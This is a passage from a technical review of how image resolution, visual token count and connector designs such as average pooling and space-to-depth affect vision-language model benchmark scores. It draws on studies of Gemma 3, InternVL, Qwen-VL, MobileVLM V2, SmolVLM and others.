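Ge and colleagues tested the missing case, though on photographs. They collected questions that a model got wrong from the whole image but right when it also received an enlarged crop of the relevant region. The crop could have helped by restoring detail lost when the software shrank the whole image, or by giving the region more tokens. To separate these effects, they made two crops of identical size and token count, one from the original image and the other by enlarging the pixels that the encoder had already received. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and repeated each operation on a random region of the same size to check for answers that became correct by chance.

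Even when the first-pass image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, or about a quarter of its width and height, enlarged pixels from that image fixed 47% to 73% of these failures, while random regions fixed 1% to 3%. For instance, a small object's purple color was visible in the shrunken image, but the model named it only when the same pixels covered more tokens.

Enlarging the old pixels fixed 69 to 73% of the object failures on V* Bench, but only 47 to 50% of the text failures on TextVQA. Some of the gap came from a cap on crop size, which kept text regions smaller. Ge and colleagues therefore varied the magnification freely, but enlarging the old pixels still left 27 to 35% of the text failures unfixed, compared with 6 to 17% of the failures on V* Bench. For objects, enlarging kept helping up to about eight times the first-pass width. For text, the benefit stopped by four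 times, and going from 8 to 32 times lost 16 to 18 points. That decline may well be the blur problem again, since letters interpolated to such a size are unlike anything in a normal training set.

This contradicts the tokens-per-glyph account as a general rule about text, but the account fits much better for text that is already legible. When Ge and colleagues shrank images less severely, to a quarter of the original pixels, only 23% of the rescued text failures needed new pixels, down from 50%. The two OCRia-1 renders differ even less, by a factor of two in pixels. The percentages cover only questions that a native-resolution crop had rescued, and the researchers supplied the correct region each time, so they don't directly measure the share of benchmark errors that better detail would fix.

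The InternVL3 results also suggest that "sequence length" poorly describes what enlargement adds. Ge and colleagues either placed the small crop in the corner of an otherwise plain 448 px tile or enlarged it to fill the tile. Both conditions add 256 tokens when each crop fits in one tile. Over V* Bench and ZoomBench, another test of small details, the small crop fixed 21% of the failures and the enlarged crop fixed 74%. Most of the small crop's tokens covered only background. Similarly, Schild and de Melo found that surrounding images with white space raised the token count of Qwen-style models but barely changed their accuracy. A longer sequence seems to help when the extra tokens divide the relevant content more finely.

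### Detail and token count together

PaliGemma's even split, like VILA's, depends on whether one adds tokens or detail first. The effect of order is clear in a study by Zhao and colleagues that varied both. They started with native-resolution images and raised the limit on visual tokens, from 1 to 36 tiles for InternVL3.5-8B and, through pixel limits, from 64 to 16,384 tokens for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on the 191 questions of V* Bench rose by 30.4 points for InternVL and 42.4 for Qwen. On 100-question samples from three other benchmarks, it rose by 7 to 14 points for InternVL and 10 to 30 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, InternVL's gain was significant only on V* Bench, while Qwen's was significant on every benchmark except TreeBench, which tests reasoning about cluttered scenes.

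This experiment is closer to the naive ablation than to a test of token count, which is how Zhao and colleagues present it. A limit of one tile forces the software to shrink a large photograph to 448 px, so raising the limit adds detail as well as tokens. In their upsampled controls, described in the previous section, images had only 224 px of detail, and going from the lowest tile limit to the highest added only 6.8 points on V* Bench instead of 30.4.

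Accuracy rises by 37.7 points between the condition with 224 px of detail and one tile and the condition with native detail and the highest limit. Adding tokens first, as in PaliGemma's control, raises accuracy by 6.8 points, and then adding detail raises it by another 30.9. Adding detail first raises accuracy by 7.3 points, and then adding tokens raises it by another 30.4. Most of the gain therefore appears only when both are added. Beyer and colleagues could report only one order, because fitting a 448 px image into 256 tokens would have required a reduction operator.

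The result also depends on how far apart the two levels of detail are. PaliGemma's control halves the image's side length. V* Bench images average about 2,250 px across, so reducing them to 224 px is a tenfold cut that erases many of the targets, and detail then unsurprisingly dominates when tokens come first. InternVL3.5 was also not trained on these blurred images, so the 30.9 points may be somewhat too high. At the highest tile limit, native detail improved scores over 224 px by 19 points on HR-Bench and 14 on MME-RealWorld, both high-resolution benchmarks, and by a statistically insignificant 8 on TreeBench.

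### Tiling as an accidental control

InternVL's preprocessing often creates an upsampled control automatically. The tile grid depends mainly on the image's aspect ratio, so a 224 px copy of a photograph and a 2,048 px copy may get the same grid and the same number of tokens, even though the smaller copy is blurred and the larger one is sharp.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B the same 3,166 questions at six image sizes. InternVL used the same number of tiles at 224 px and 2,048 px for 2,223 of the questions (70%). They also compared average counts across all 26 models in their study. Within each combination of InternVL series and benchmark, the highest average was typically 1.22 times the lowest, and never more than 1.55. For the Qwen models, the count grew by a factor of 34 to 88 between 224 and 2,048 px.

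In InternVL, then, image size mostly changes detail, and this shows in how well different quantities predict the error rate. For V* Bench, Zhao and colleagues replaced the token count in their scaling law with a measure they call effective pixels,

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \min(P_{\text{input}}, P_{\text{grid}})$$

where P_input is the area of the image supplied to the model and P_grid is the area its grid can represent, leaving out the thumbnail. Enlarging a small image doesn't raise P_eff, and neither does supplying a photograph too large for the grid.

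| Model series | Variance explained using token count | Variance explained using effective pixels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 59% | 94% |
| InternVL3 | 55% | 94% |
| InternVL3.5 | 52% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% | 91% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the choice of measure made almost no difference. This is expected because the model's token count is nearly proportional to its pixel count, so the two measures carry much the same information. For InternVL3.5, using effective pixels also reduced the typical error in predicting results at image sizes left out of the fit from 10.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

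The InternVL rows are good evidence that detail matters when the token sequence hardly changes. They don't show that token count is unimportant, because it barely varied in these rows, and the tile-limit experiment above found a large effect when it did vary. Adding token count to a fit that already included effective pixels improved the fit very little. But some of the fitted constants reached the limits of the search or fell to zero, so Zhao and colleagues decline to separate the two effects.

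The natural matching is also incomplete, because the tile count changes for about 30% of the questions. An analysis that needs a token-matched control should drop those questions or analyse them separately. They may differ from the rest, because the grid depends on the shape of the image. Blur is uncontrolled, as in any test on a finished model, although a tiled model was presumably trained on many enlarged small images. The nominal size can also be misleading, because many MME-RealWorld images are smaller than 2,048 px, so the researchers were enlarging them at that setting too. The comparison between InternVL and Qwen isn't matched at all, since the two families differ in encoder, training and language model.

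### Larger patches and strides

Scaling the patch size with the image also keeps the token count fixed. A 448 px image with p = 28 gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, as many as a 224 px image with the usual p = 14. The connector needs no reduction operator, and the encoder grid stays the same, which is not possible with any connector-based control.

Larger patches require changes to the encoder. Its first layer turns the raw values of each patch into a vector, and a 28 px colour patch has 2,352 values, compared with 588 for a 14 px patch. That layer therefore needs new or resized weights, and the later layers were trained on vectors that describe smaller patches. The encoder must also compress four times as many pixels into one vector before any patches have exchanged information. If the larger image shows no benefit, the extra detail may be useless, or the first layer may have discarded it. FlexiViT,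 which Beyer and colleagues mention as a technique for flexible resolution, reduces the mismatch between encoder and patch size by training one vision transformer with many patch sizes.

Convolutional and hybrid encoders get a similar result by shrinking the feature grid in stages, which gives them a larger stride (the distance in pixels between neighbouring output features). *FastVLM* (Vasu, Faghri and colleagues) compared FastViT, a hybrid with a total stride of 32 px, with the vision transformer ViT-L/14. FastViT turns a 768 px image into 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, the same number that ViT-L/14 produces from a 336 px image. With both encoders trainable, FastViT scored higher on TextVQA (62.3 against 59.2) and DocVQA (34.4 against 28.7), but slightly lower on GQA (62.7 against 63.5).

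Finer detail should improve reading but not performance on everyday scenes, and these results fit that pattern. But the encoders differ in architecture, pretraining and size (FastViT has about 36 million parameters and ViT-L/14 about 300 million), so we can't attribute the gain to resolution. In the same paper, Vasu and colleagues added a further downsampling stage to make FastViTHD, which produces 256 tokens from a 1,024 px image. Two versions of the convolutional encoder ConvNeXt produce 256 tokens from a 512 px image. FastViTHD averaged 63.9 over five benchmarks, compared with 61.3 for the smaller ConvNeXt and 63.9 for the larger. Doubling the image side at a fixed token count therefore appears to gain 2.6 points or nothing, depending on which ConvNeXt is the baseline.

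An upsampled control would help here too. Running FastViTHD on images shrunk to 512 px and enlarged to 1,024 would keep the encoder, its stride and the 256 tokens the same. Any drop in performance would reflect the missing detail, plus any effect of the unfamiliar blur.

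## Average pooling

Average pooling leaves the encoder unchanged and shrinks its output afterwards. It divides the encoder grid into square windows and replaces the features in each window with their mean. If x with subscripts a and b is the feature in row a and column b, counting from zero, then k by k pooling produces the tokens

$$y_{i,j} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{a=0}^{k-1}\sum_{b=0}^{k-1} x_{ki+a,\;kj+b}$$

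An 896 px image with 14 px patches has 896 / 14 = 64 patches per side, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 features. Averaging over 4 × 4 windows reduces these to 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, each covering 56 × 56 px. A 448 px image needs 2 × 2 windows to reach 256 tokens, and a 224 px image needs no pooling. With k × k windows, each token averages K = k² features, so K rises from 1 at 224 px to 4 at 448 px and 16 at 896 px. The side effects of averaging therefore tend to be largest at the highest resolution.

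### What the mean keeps

Average pooling has no weights and keeps vectors the same width whatever the window size, so large and small images can use identical connectors, and added parameters can't explain a gain. *MobileVLM V2* (Chu, Qiao et al., 2024) compares a connector that outputs 576 tokens with the same connector plus 2 × 2 pooling, which outputs 144. Both versions have 6.30 million parameters.

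Average pooling gives the same result before or after a purely linear projection, because the mean of the projected vectors equals the projection of the original vectors' mean. Gemma 3 uses a linear projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*. MobileVLM V2 applies a nonlinear function to each feature before pooling. The order matters there because training can shape what each feature contributes to the mean.

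Averaging smooths the grid. Suppose that some property of the features rises and falls across the image in a regular wave with f cycles per patch. Averaging k neighbours along that direction multiplies the height of the wave by

$$A(f) = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi f k)}{k\,\sin(\pi f)}\right|$$

Average pooling with 4 × 4 windows reduces a wave that repeats every eight patches to 65% of its amplitude and removes one that repeats every four patches. Doubling the image side adds this kind of fine variation between neighbouring patches. The extra detail can reach the language model only if the encoder represents it in the features in a form that survives averaging.

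Average pooling also discards the arrangement of features inside each window. The sixteen features in a 4 × 4 window have the same mean in any order, so if each feature described only its own patch, a window containing "18" would be indistinguishable from one containing "81". In practice the loss is smaller, because the encoder's features also carry position and context. The feature for a 1 on the left, for example, differs from that for a 1 on the right. But pooling still reduces sixteen vectors to one of the same width, and the language model can't recover information that the encoder stored only in the differences between them.

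### How pooling shortens tokens

Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. Take K features of length 1, and let c be their cosine similarity averaged over all pairs. The squared length of the mean is the sum of all K² dot products divided by K². Of these products, K pair a feature with itself and equal 1, while the other K(K − 1) average c. The length is therefore

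$$\lVert y \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{K + K(K-1)c}{K^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

The values of c below are illustrative:

| Mean cosine c within the window | No pooling | 2 × 2 (K = 4) | 4 × 4 (K = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

At c = 0.4, raising the image resolution from 224 to 448 and then 896 px at a fixed 256 tokens reduces the average token norm from 1 to 0.74 and then 0.66. The language model's input scale would therefore differ between conditions even if the larger images held no extra detail.

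The real change could be smaller. A window covers the same part of the scene at 448 and 896 px, but each patch covers less of it at 896 px, so neighbouring patches may well have more similar features. If c rose from 0.4 to 0.52, the 4 × 4 tokens would have the same length as the 2 × 2 tokens, 0.74. Whether c rises this much has to be measured for each encoder.

The length of pooled tokens also varies within an image. With 4 × 4 pooling, a window on a plain wall, where c might be 0.9, gives a token of length 0.95, while a window on crowded print, where c might be 0.1, gives one of length 0.40. The shortest tokens therefore come from the busiest parts of the image, which are often the parts that a resolution experiment is about.

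Real features also differ in length before pooling, and longer ones contribute more to the mean. At c = 0.4, a feature ten times as long as each of its 15 neighbours contributes about as much as all 15 combined.

### When normalisation removes the difference

RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Doubling or halving the input leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An RMSNorm layer therefore removes differences in vector length if it comes straight after pooling, or if only a linear projection with no bias term separates them.

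Two sources together suggest that Gemma 3 has a normalisation layer after pooling. The documentation of MaxText, a library for training language models, describes an exit layer that pools Gemma 3's features before a separate module projects them. The *gemma3 mm* documentation of vLLM, software for running trained models, describes a connector that applies both projection and normalisation.

Other designs preserve some information about the original length. If a model adds a position vector to each token before normalising, position makes up a larger share of a short token than of a long one. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 adds position vectors just before its final normalisation, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, although that version has no pooling. A nonlinear layer or an added constant between pooling and normalisation has a similar effect.

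The language model's own normalisation doesn't fully correct for differences in token length. In the usual design, each layer reads a normalised copy of a token but adds its output to the original. If a layer adds a vector of length 0.5, the addition is 53% as long as a wall token of length 0.95 but 125% as long as a print token of length 0.40, so later layers may replace the print token's content sooner. Training can correct for an average change in length by scaling up the projection, but this doesn't correct for differences between tokens, because a linear projection scales long and short tokens alike.

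Even perfect normalisation leaves the directions of the tokens as they are, and pooling makes these more alike. If features from two different windows have an average cosine of b, and c is again the average within each window, then the cosine between the two pooled tokens is

$$\cos(y_1, y_2) = \frac{K\,b}{1+(K-1)\,c}$$

With b = 0.3 and c = 0.4, this is 0.30 without pooling, 0.55 with 2 × 2 windows and 0.69 with 4 × 4 windows. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each patch and keeps what the patches share. The language model then has to distinguish between tokens that are more alike. Normalisation doesn't make them less similar, because it doesn't change the angle between them.

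### Gemma 3 at three resolutions

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the clearest published resolution experiment with a fixed token count. The developers trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on a short schedule with one of three frozen vision encoders, which took images at 256, 448 or 896 px. Each image produced 256 tokens at every resolution.

| Input | DocVQA | InfoVQA | TextVQA |
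|---|---|---|---|
| 256 px | 31.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| 448 px | 45.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| 896 px | 59.8 | 33.7 | 58.0 |

The model with the 896 px encoder outscored the one with the 256 px encoder by 27.9 points on DocVQA, 10.6 on InfoVQA (InfographicVQA) and 13.9 on TextVQA. A longer token sequence can't explain any of these differences.

The report doesn't give the patch size of the 256 px encoder, but 16 px patches would produce a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 256 tokens without pooling. With 14 px patches, 256 / 14 is about 18.3, and no whole-number pooling window reduces an 18 × 18 grid of 324 features to 256. Using 16 px patches also fits the developers' remark that the higher-resolution encoders use pooling. Hugging Face's *ViT-SO400M-16-SigLIP-i18n-256* is a SigLIP model with 16 px patches and 256 px input, but its existence doesn't prove that Google DeepMind used it.

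At 896 px, the stated 4 × 4 windows give 256 tokens only with 14 px patches, as in the released model. At 448 px, 14 px patches and 2 × 2 windows give 256 tokens, while 16 px patches would again leave a grid that doesn't divide evenly. The most likely set-up is therefore:

| Input | Patch size | Encoder grid | Window | Features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 px | 16 px | 16 × 16 | none | 1 |
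| 448 px | 14 px | 32 × 32 | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 896 px | 14 px | 64 × 64 | 4 × 4 | 16 |

If so, the step from 256 to 448 px adds detail but also changes the patch size and introduces pooling. The step from 448 to 896 px is a cleaner comparison because both conditions use the same patch size and operator, though it still quadruples the window area. Over this step, scores rise by 14.4 points on DocVQA, 4.5 on TextVQA and 2.1 on InfoVQA.

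The encoders also differ in training. Google DeepMind presents the table as a test of how input resolution affects encoder pre-training, so each encoder had been trained on images of its own input size. This avoids the mismatch that may have lowered MobileVLM's 168 px scores, but the 896 px encoder may have learned better features in general. It also uses far more computation per image, since going from 256 to 896 px produces 16 times as many patches and 256 times as many patch pairs for attention to compare.

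Even so, finer detail very probably explains much of the gain on DocVQA. If a page 11 inches high fills the square input, 10-point type is about 3 px tall at 256 px, 6 px at 448 px and 11 px at 896 px. No encoder can reliably read letters 3 px tall, however good its features are. An upsampled control on the 896 px encoder could settle how much the other factors matter, since the encoder's training, compute and 4 × 4 windows would stay fixed.

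InfoVQA is harder to explain, because its score rose by only 2.1 points from 448 to 896 px even though infographics are full of small print. Google DeepMind also tested Pan & Scan, an optional method that cuts an image into crops at inference and enlarges each to 896 px, adding 256 tokens per crop. It raised InfoVQA from 44.1 to 57.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 59.4 to 76.4 for the 27-billion-parameter one, while TextVQA rose by less than 2 points for both. Pan & Scan adds detail and tokens and also reduces the distortion from squeezing a tall image into a square, so the gains can't be attributed to a single cause. But one 896 px view averaged down to 256 tokens evidently leaves out much of the infographic content that the model could use, which may explain the small gain from higher resolution.

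Gemma 4's 3 × 3 windows keep K at 9, so switching between its token budgets changes detail and token count but not the amount of averaging. The Gemma 3 experiment instead held the token count fixed while K changed.

### Finer CT features and stronger averaging

*Resolution Meets Reduction* (Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues, 2026) compares five connectors that reduce tokens, one of which uses average pooling, in models trained to write radiology reports from three-dimensional CT scans. It matches the number of tokens entering the language model, so higher resolution requires stronger compression. Higher resolution did not improve the results on average, and it helped only the connectors that could handle the stronger compression.

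One of their two ways of raising resolution shows why average pooling might gain nothing. The encoder Curia processes 192 slices of each scan separately. In the baseline, the software averages groups of 24 slices, which leaves eight layers of features. In the higher-resolution version it averages groups of three, which leaves 64 layers. Matching the token counts then requires eight times more reduction in the connector. If a pooling connector applies that reduction along the same axis, it averages eight means of three slices each, which is exactly the mean of the original 24. The tokens would be identical to the baseline's, and any difference in score would be random. Pooling could differ from the baseline only by keeping more layers and averaging more within each one. (The encoder also receives the same pixels in both versions, so a gain for any other connector would come from features that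 the baseline averaged away, not from finer source detail.)

Cropping worked much better than enlarging the input. Suprijadi and colleagues cut each scan down to the relevant anatomy before encoding it, so the same number of tokens covered less of the body in more detail. This improved the main clinical score in 19 of 20 settings, by an average of 3.7 points for the encoder Primus and 1.1 for Curia. Unlike a larger input, a crop needs no extra averaging, so the result is consistent with averaging substantially reducing performance. But cropping also removes background and gives the anatomy more tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

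### Averaging text without removing tokens

Pooling blends the features of a word in an image and leaves fewer tokens to represent them. *Find the Fungible* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in a small experiment. The paper introduces Varest, a method that groups image features by object and tries to keep text unmerged, and the experiment tested whether text needs to stay unmerged.

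Fu and colleagues placed each of 45 words cropped from photographs on a 336 px canvas without resizing it, and had an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B transcribe it. They averaged the encoder features within pairs of horizontally neighbouring patches, using only patches at least half covered by the word. In one version, the mean replaced both features, so all 576 tokens stayed in place. In the other, they kept one copy of the mean and removed the second token. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of background patch pairs.

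| Pairs averaged | Text, all tokens kept | Text, one of each pair deleted | Background, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| 4 | 33 | 32 | 35 |
| All text pairs | 34 | 30 | 35 |

Blending every text pair reduced the number of correct readings by one, and also deleting half of the tokens reduced it by four more. In the background control, deleting the same number of background tokens left the score at 35, so a shorter sequence is unlikely to be harmful in itself.

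With so few words, these differences are weak evidence. Even if the five words lost in the worst condition were the only ones whose result changed, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. The difference of four words between keeping and deleting tokens would give 0.13. The scores with all tokens kept also go from 34 to 33 and back to 34 as the number of averaged pairs increases, which looks like noise.

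The test also pools less than most resolution experiments do. Each mean combined two features, compared with four or 16 in Gemma 3's higher-resolution conditions. At c = 0.4, the mean of a pair has length 0.84. However, LLaVA had never trained on averaged features or on words with missing tokens, and training might have reduced both kinds of error.

The column with all tokens kept is more relevant to a token-matched comparison. A word has the same number of tokens in the pooled large image as in the unpooled small one, so having few tokens harms both, while blending affects only the large image. The same technique could separate these two effects in a full resolution study. For a 448 px image, one condition would pass on all 1,024 features, a second would write each 2 × 2 mean back into its four positions, and a third would pass on only the 256 means. Comparing the first two conditions would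 measure the harm from blending, and comparing the last two would measure the harm from having fewer tokens.

### The direction of the bias

MobileVLM V2 gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Chu and colleagues trained models with and without 2 × 2 pooling on the same 336 px images:

| Language model | Token count | TextVQA | GQA | MMBench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no pooling | 576 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
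| 1.4 billion parameters, pooled | 144 | 53.1 | 59.3 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, no pooling | 576 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, pooled | 144 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 69.2 | 74.8 |

With the larger language model, pooling lowered TextVQA by 4.5 points. Chu and colleagues point to the benchmark's many small objects as an explanation. The loss comes from both blending and having fewer tokens, so it is probably an upper limit on the loss from blending alone. Even so, it equals the 4.5 points Gemma 3 gained on TextVQA between 448 and 896 px, and Gemma's windows at 896 px are four times the size.

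For questions about text, pooling most likely makes the measured benefit of resolution too small. It blends neighbouring patches only in the larger image, or more heavily there, and removes the fine differences between them that reading depends on. Pooling probably lowers Gemma 3's measured gains on DocVQA and TextVQA, although the encoder at 896 px is also better trained and uses more compute, which raises them. A flat result, such as InfoVQA's above 448 px, is weak evidence that finer detail has no value.

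The bias is probably smaller for questions about a whole scene, and its direction is less certain. Pooling lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's GQA score by 2.0 points and left its ScienceQA score unchanged, while the smaller model's ScienceQA score rose by 1.3 points. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, image scores also levelled off before document scores did. Many neighbouring features encode whether a photograph shows a beach, so their mean preserves that information.

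Average pooling could help a large image score higher than an unpooled small one on whole-scene questions, even if the model uses no finer detail. If 16 features carry the same information with independent errors, their mean has one-sixteenth of the error variance. Neighbouring features share many of their errors, so the real improvement would be smaller, but it could easily explain a gain of a point or two on such questions at matched token counts. An upsampled control would help detect this effect, because the blurred image goes through the same pooling and would show the same gain.

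## Space-to-depth

Space-to-depth merges the same square windows as average pooling but joins their features end to end instead of averaging them. A learned layer then maps each long vector to the width the language model expects. The rearrangement loses no information, though the learned layer may. That layer grows with the window, so two conditions with equal token counts at different resolutions have connectors of different sizes.

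### The rearrangement on a 4 × 4 grid

Number the features of a small encoder grid from 1 to 16. With r = 2, the operation stacks each 2 × 2 block into one vector:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&2&3&4\\5&6&7&8\\9&10&11&12\\13&14&15&16\end{bmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{bmatrix}[1,2,5,6]&[3,4,7,8]\\ [9,10,13,14]&[11,12,15,16]\end{bmatrix}$$

If each feature has C values, sixteen vectors of length C become four vectors of length 4C. The total is 16C values before and after, and reversing the step recovers the original grid exactly. For a grid of h by w features,

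$$h \times w \times C \;\rightarrow\; \frac{h}{r} \times \frac{w}{r} \times r^2C$$

A linear layer or small network then maps each stacked vector to D values, the width of the language model's tokens. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shao, Tao et al., 2025) lists the InternVL and Qwen2 series among the models that use this operation, usually with r = 2. The 2 × 2 concatenation in VILA's resolution experiment was the same operation.

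Because r is a whole number, only certain image sizes give an exact match. With 14 px patches and a target of 256 tokens, the available sizes are 224, 448, 672 and 896 px.

Many vision-language model reports call space-to-depth "pixel shuffle", a name that comes from the reverse operation. *Real-Time Single Image and Video Super-Resolution* (Shi, Caballero and colleagues, 2016) introduced that operation, which rearranges H × W × r²C into rH × rW × C. Its network enlarged images, and it saved computation by working on a small grid and spreading the channels out into pixels only at the end. Shao and colleagues more accurately call space-to-depth "pixel unshuffle", and NVILA calls it "spatial-to-channel". Implementations also stack the values in different orders. The order makes no difference to a linear layer trained from scratch, but loading trained weights into code that uses a different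 order would scramble the tokens.

Averaging features that differ gives a shorter vector than averaging features that are alike, so a window of crowded print starts out with a shorter vector than a window of plain wall. Stacking avoids this because, if every feature has length 1, a stack of K = r² features has length √K however much the features differ. The usual random initialisation makes weights smaller as the number of inputs grows, which cancels the factor √K at the start of training.

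### What the projection must discard

Suppose that C = 1,152 and D = 2,048, and that the connector is one linear layer. The layer has r²CD weights:

| Image | r | Length of stacked vector | Weights | Dimensions it must discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | 1 | 1,152 | 2.4 million | 0 |
| 448 px | 2 | 4,608 | 9.4 million | 2,560 |
| 896 px | 4 | 18,432 | 37.7 million | 16,384 |

All three conditions give the language model 256 tokens. But the connector for the largest image has 16 times as many weights as the connector for the smallest. It must also compress every nine input values into one, while the connector for the smallest image doesn't need to compress its input.

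The last column follows from linear algebra. The output of a linear layer with 2,048 outputs depends on at most 2,048 independent directions in its input. With 4,608 inputs, the stacked vector can therefore change in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing the token. A nonlinear network also gives some different inputs the same token, because no continuous function from a 4,608-dimensional space to a 2,048-dimensional one is one-to-one.

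The projector may lose less than 56% of the useful information at r = 2, because neighbouring features resemble one another. The stacked vectors may vary mainly along far fewer than 4,608 directions, and training should lead the layer to keep those that help. Researchers can check for a loss by training a simple probe to read characters from the features before and after the projector, as the later section on measurement describes for Qwen models. Average pooling is more restrictive, since it leaves only 1,152 dimensions at any r, while space-to-depth can pass on up to 1.8 times as many with these widths.

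The number of dimensions the layer must discard depends on the language model as well as on r. With D = 4,096, the layer at r = 2 would discard only 512 dimensions instead of 2,560, so the same token-matched control could lose more information in a small model than in a large one.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the forced loss at r = 2 is zero because four encoder features of 1,024 values each fit exactly into one 4,096-value language model token. *MS-Resampler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports scores for this model with space-to-depth at three strengths. The image stays at 336 px, so the encoder grid is always 24 × 24. POPE tests whether a model correctly identifies the objects in an image.

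| r | Token count | TextVQA | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 576 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 85.9 |
| 2 | 144 | 54.2 | 60.2 | 87.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 52.2 | 58.7 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 48.1 | 57.2 | 84.6 |

The TextVQA score falls by 4.0 points at r = 2, even though the token is wide enough to hold all four features. The drop must come from the shorter sequence or from a connector that is harder to train. The POPE score hardly changes at any strength, so a resolution study that used only questions like POPE's would show little harm from the operator.

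### Average pooling as a special case

Divide the linear layer's weights into K blocks, one for each position in the window. The token is then

$$y = W_1x_1 + W_2x_2 + \dots + W_Kx_K$$

If every block equals V/K for some matrix V, then y is V times the mean of the features, which is average pooling followed by a linear layer. To see what unequal blocks add, write each block as the average block plus a deviation, so that the deviations Δ sum to zero. With a bar for the mean,

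$$y = K\,\overline{W}\,\bar{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

The first term is average pooling. The second depends on how each feature differs from the mean and where it sits in the window, both of which pooling discards. It lets the token for "18" differ from the token for "81". Fu and colleagues found that averaging neighbouring text features could by itself change a letter or a unit in the model's transcription. The second term could help prevent such errors.

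Comparing the two operators at the same r therefore measures the combined effect of arrangement and the extra weights. Shuffling the features within each window before stacking, with a new random order each time, would help separate these effects. The number of weights would stay the same, but position in the stack would carry no information. Because the encoder's features already contain some information about position, this test would probably understate the value of arrangement.

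In *LLaVA-UHD v4*, Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared averaging and space-to-depth directly, though inside the encoder. After the sixth layer of SigLIP 2, they reduced each 2 × 2 window to one feature, either by averaging or by space-to-depth with a small network. Every version then had a second fourfold reduction after the encoder. The averages below cover eight benchmarks, including OCRBench.

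| Reduction inside the encoder | OCRBench, in-house data | Average, in-house data | OCRBench, open data | Average, open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 75.7 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| Space-to-depth, random start | 78.6 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| Space-to-depth, averaging start | 79.5 | 69.9 | 63.7 | 62.1 |

On the developers' own training data, space-to-depth improved text reading by 2.9 points but barely changed the overall score. Spatial arrangement should matter most for reading text, so these results are a plausible estimate of the value of preserving it. On open data, the same change lowered the OCRBench score by 4.2 points. A network with space-to-depth can closely imitate averaging, so the likely cause of the drop is training rather than a lack of capacity.

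The third row supports this. Its network starts as four copies of the previous encoder layer's feed-forward network, one per feature, and averages their outputs, so it begins close to average pooling and can learn to depart from it. On open data, this version scored 5.0 points higher on OCRBench than the randomly initialized version, but it also used about 6% more computation in the encoder, so initialization isn't the only difference between them. The open-data scores for average pooling match those of another method in the same table on all eight benchmarks, which may be a copying error. If so, the true score for average pooling is unknown, but the gap between the two space-to-depth versions is unaffected.

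*LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) used a related method, replacing the plain mean with a weighted average whose weights depend on the content. It set the weights to be roughly equal early in training to keep optimisation stable.

Li and colleagues also tested the pooling connector from MobileVLM V2 in the *MS-Resampler* experiments. It scored 56.4 on TextVQA with 144 tokens, 55.1 with 64 and 53.6 with 36. Its lead over space-to-depth grew from 2.2 points to 2.9 and then 5.5 as the stacked vectors became longer. The connector also includes a small convolution that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, so pooling may not explain the lead. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that space-to-depth must be better because it discards less.

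### Stronger compression in SmolVLM

*SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) compared r = 2 with r = 4 in a family of models small enough for phones and laptops. The released models have 256 million, 500 million and 2.2 billion parameters. The smaller two use an encoder with 16 px patches, so a 512 px image produces 1,024 features. Space-to-depth reduces these to 256 tokens at r = 2 and 64 at r = 4.

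Larger models such as InternVL use r = 2, but Marafioti and colleagues found that their smaller models did better with r = 4. They attribute this to the shorter sequence, which reduces the load on attention and makes long inputs easier to handle. The smaller language models do seem to have trouble with length, since those with 135 and 360 million parameters struggled when extended beyond about 8,000 tokens of context, while the one with 1.7 billion was stable at 16,000.

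Going from r = 2 to r = 4 also quadruples the number of weights in a linear connector, which could explain part of the benefit. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

Marafioti and colleagues warn that a larger r packs a larger region into each token and harms tasks that need precise location, including reading text. Their ablation chart wouldn't clearly show this harm, because it averages captioning scores with question-answering accuracy. The average could rise because small models got better at captioning, even if they got worse at reading small text.

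For a resolution study, the result is mainly a reason for caution about the unmatched comparison. If a small model handles long sequences poorly, giving it a larger image and all the resulting tokens could make finer detail look useless or even harmful. A token-matched control removes the effect of the longer sequence, so a small model could gain more from higher resolution in the matched comparison than in the unmatched one.

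### Scaling and compressing in NVILA

NVILA uses space-to-depth in a strategy called "scale-then-compress", which raises image resolution first and then reduces the number of tokens. Its 2024 experiments also show how much a wide projector can depend on training.

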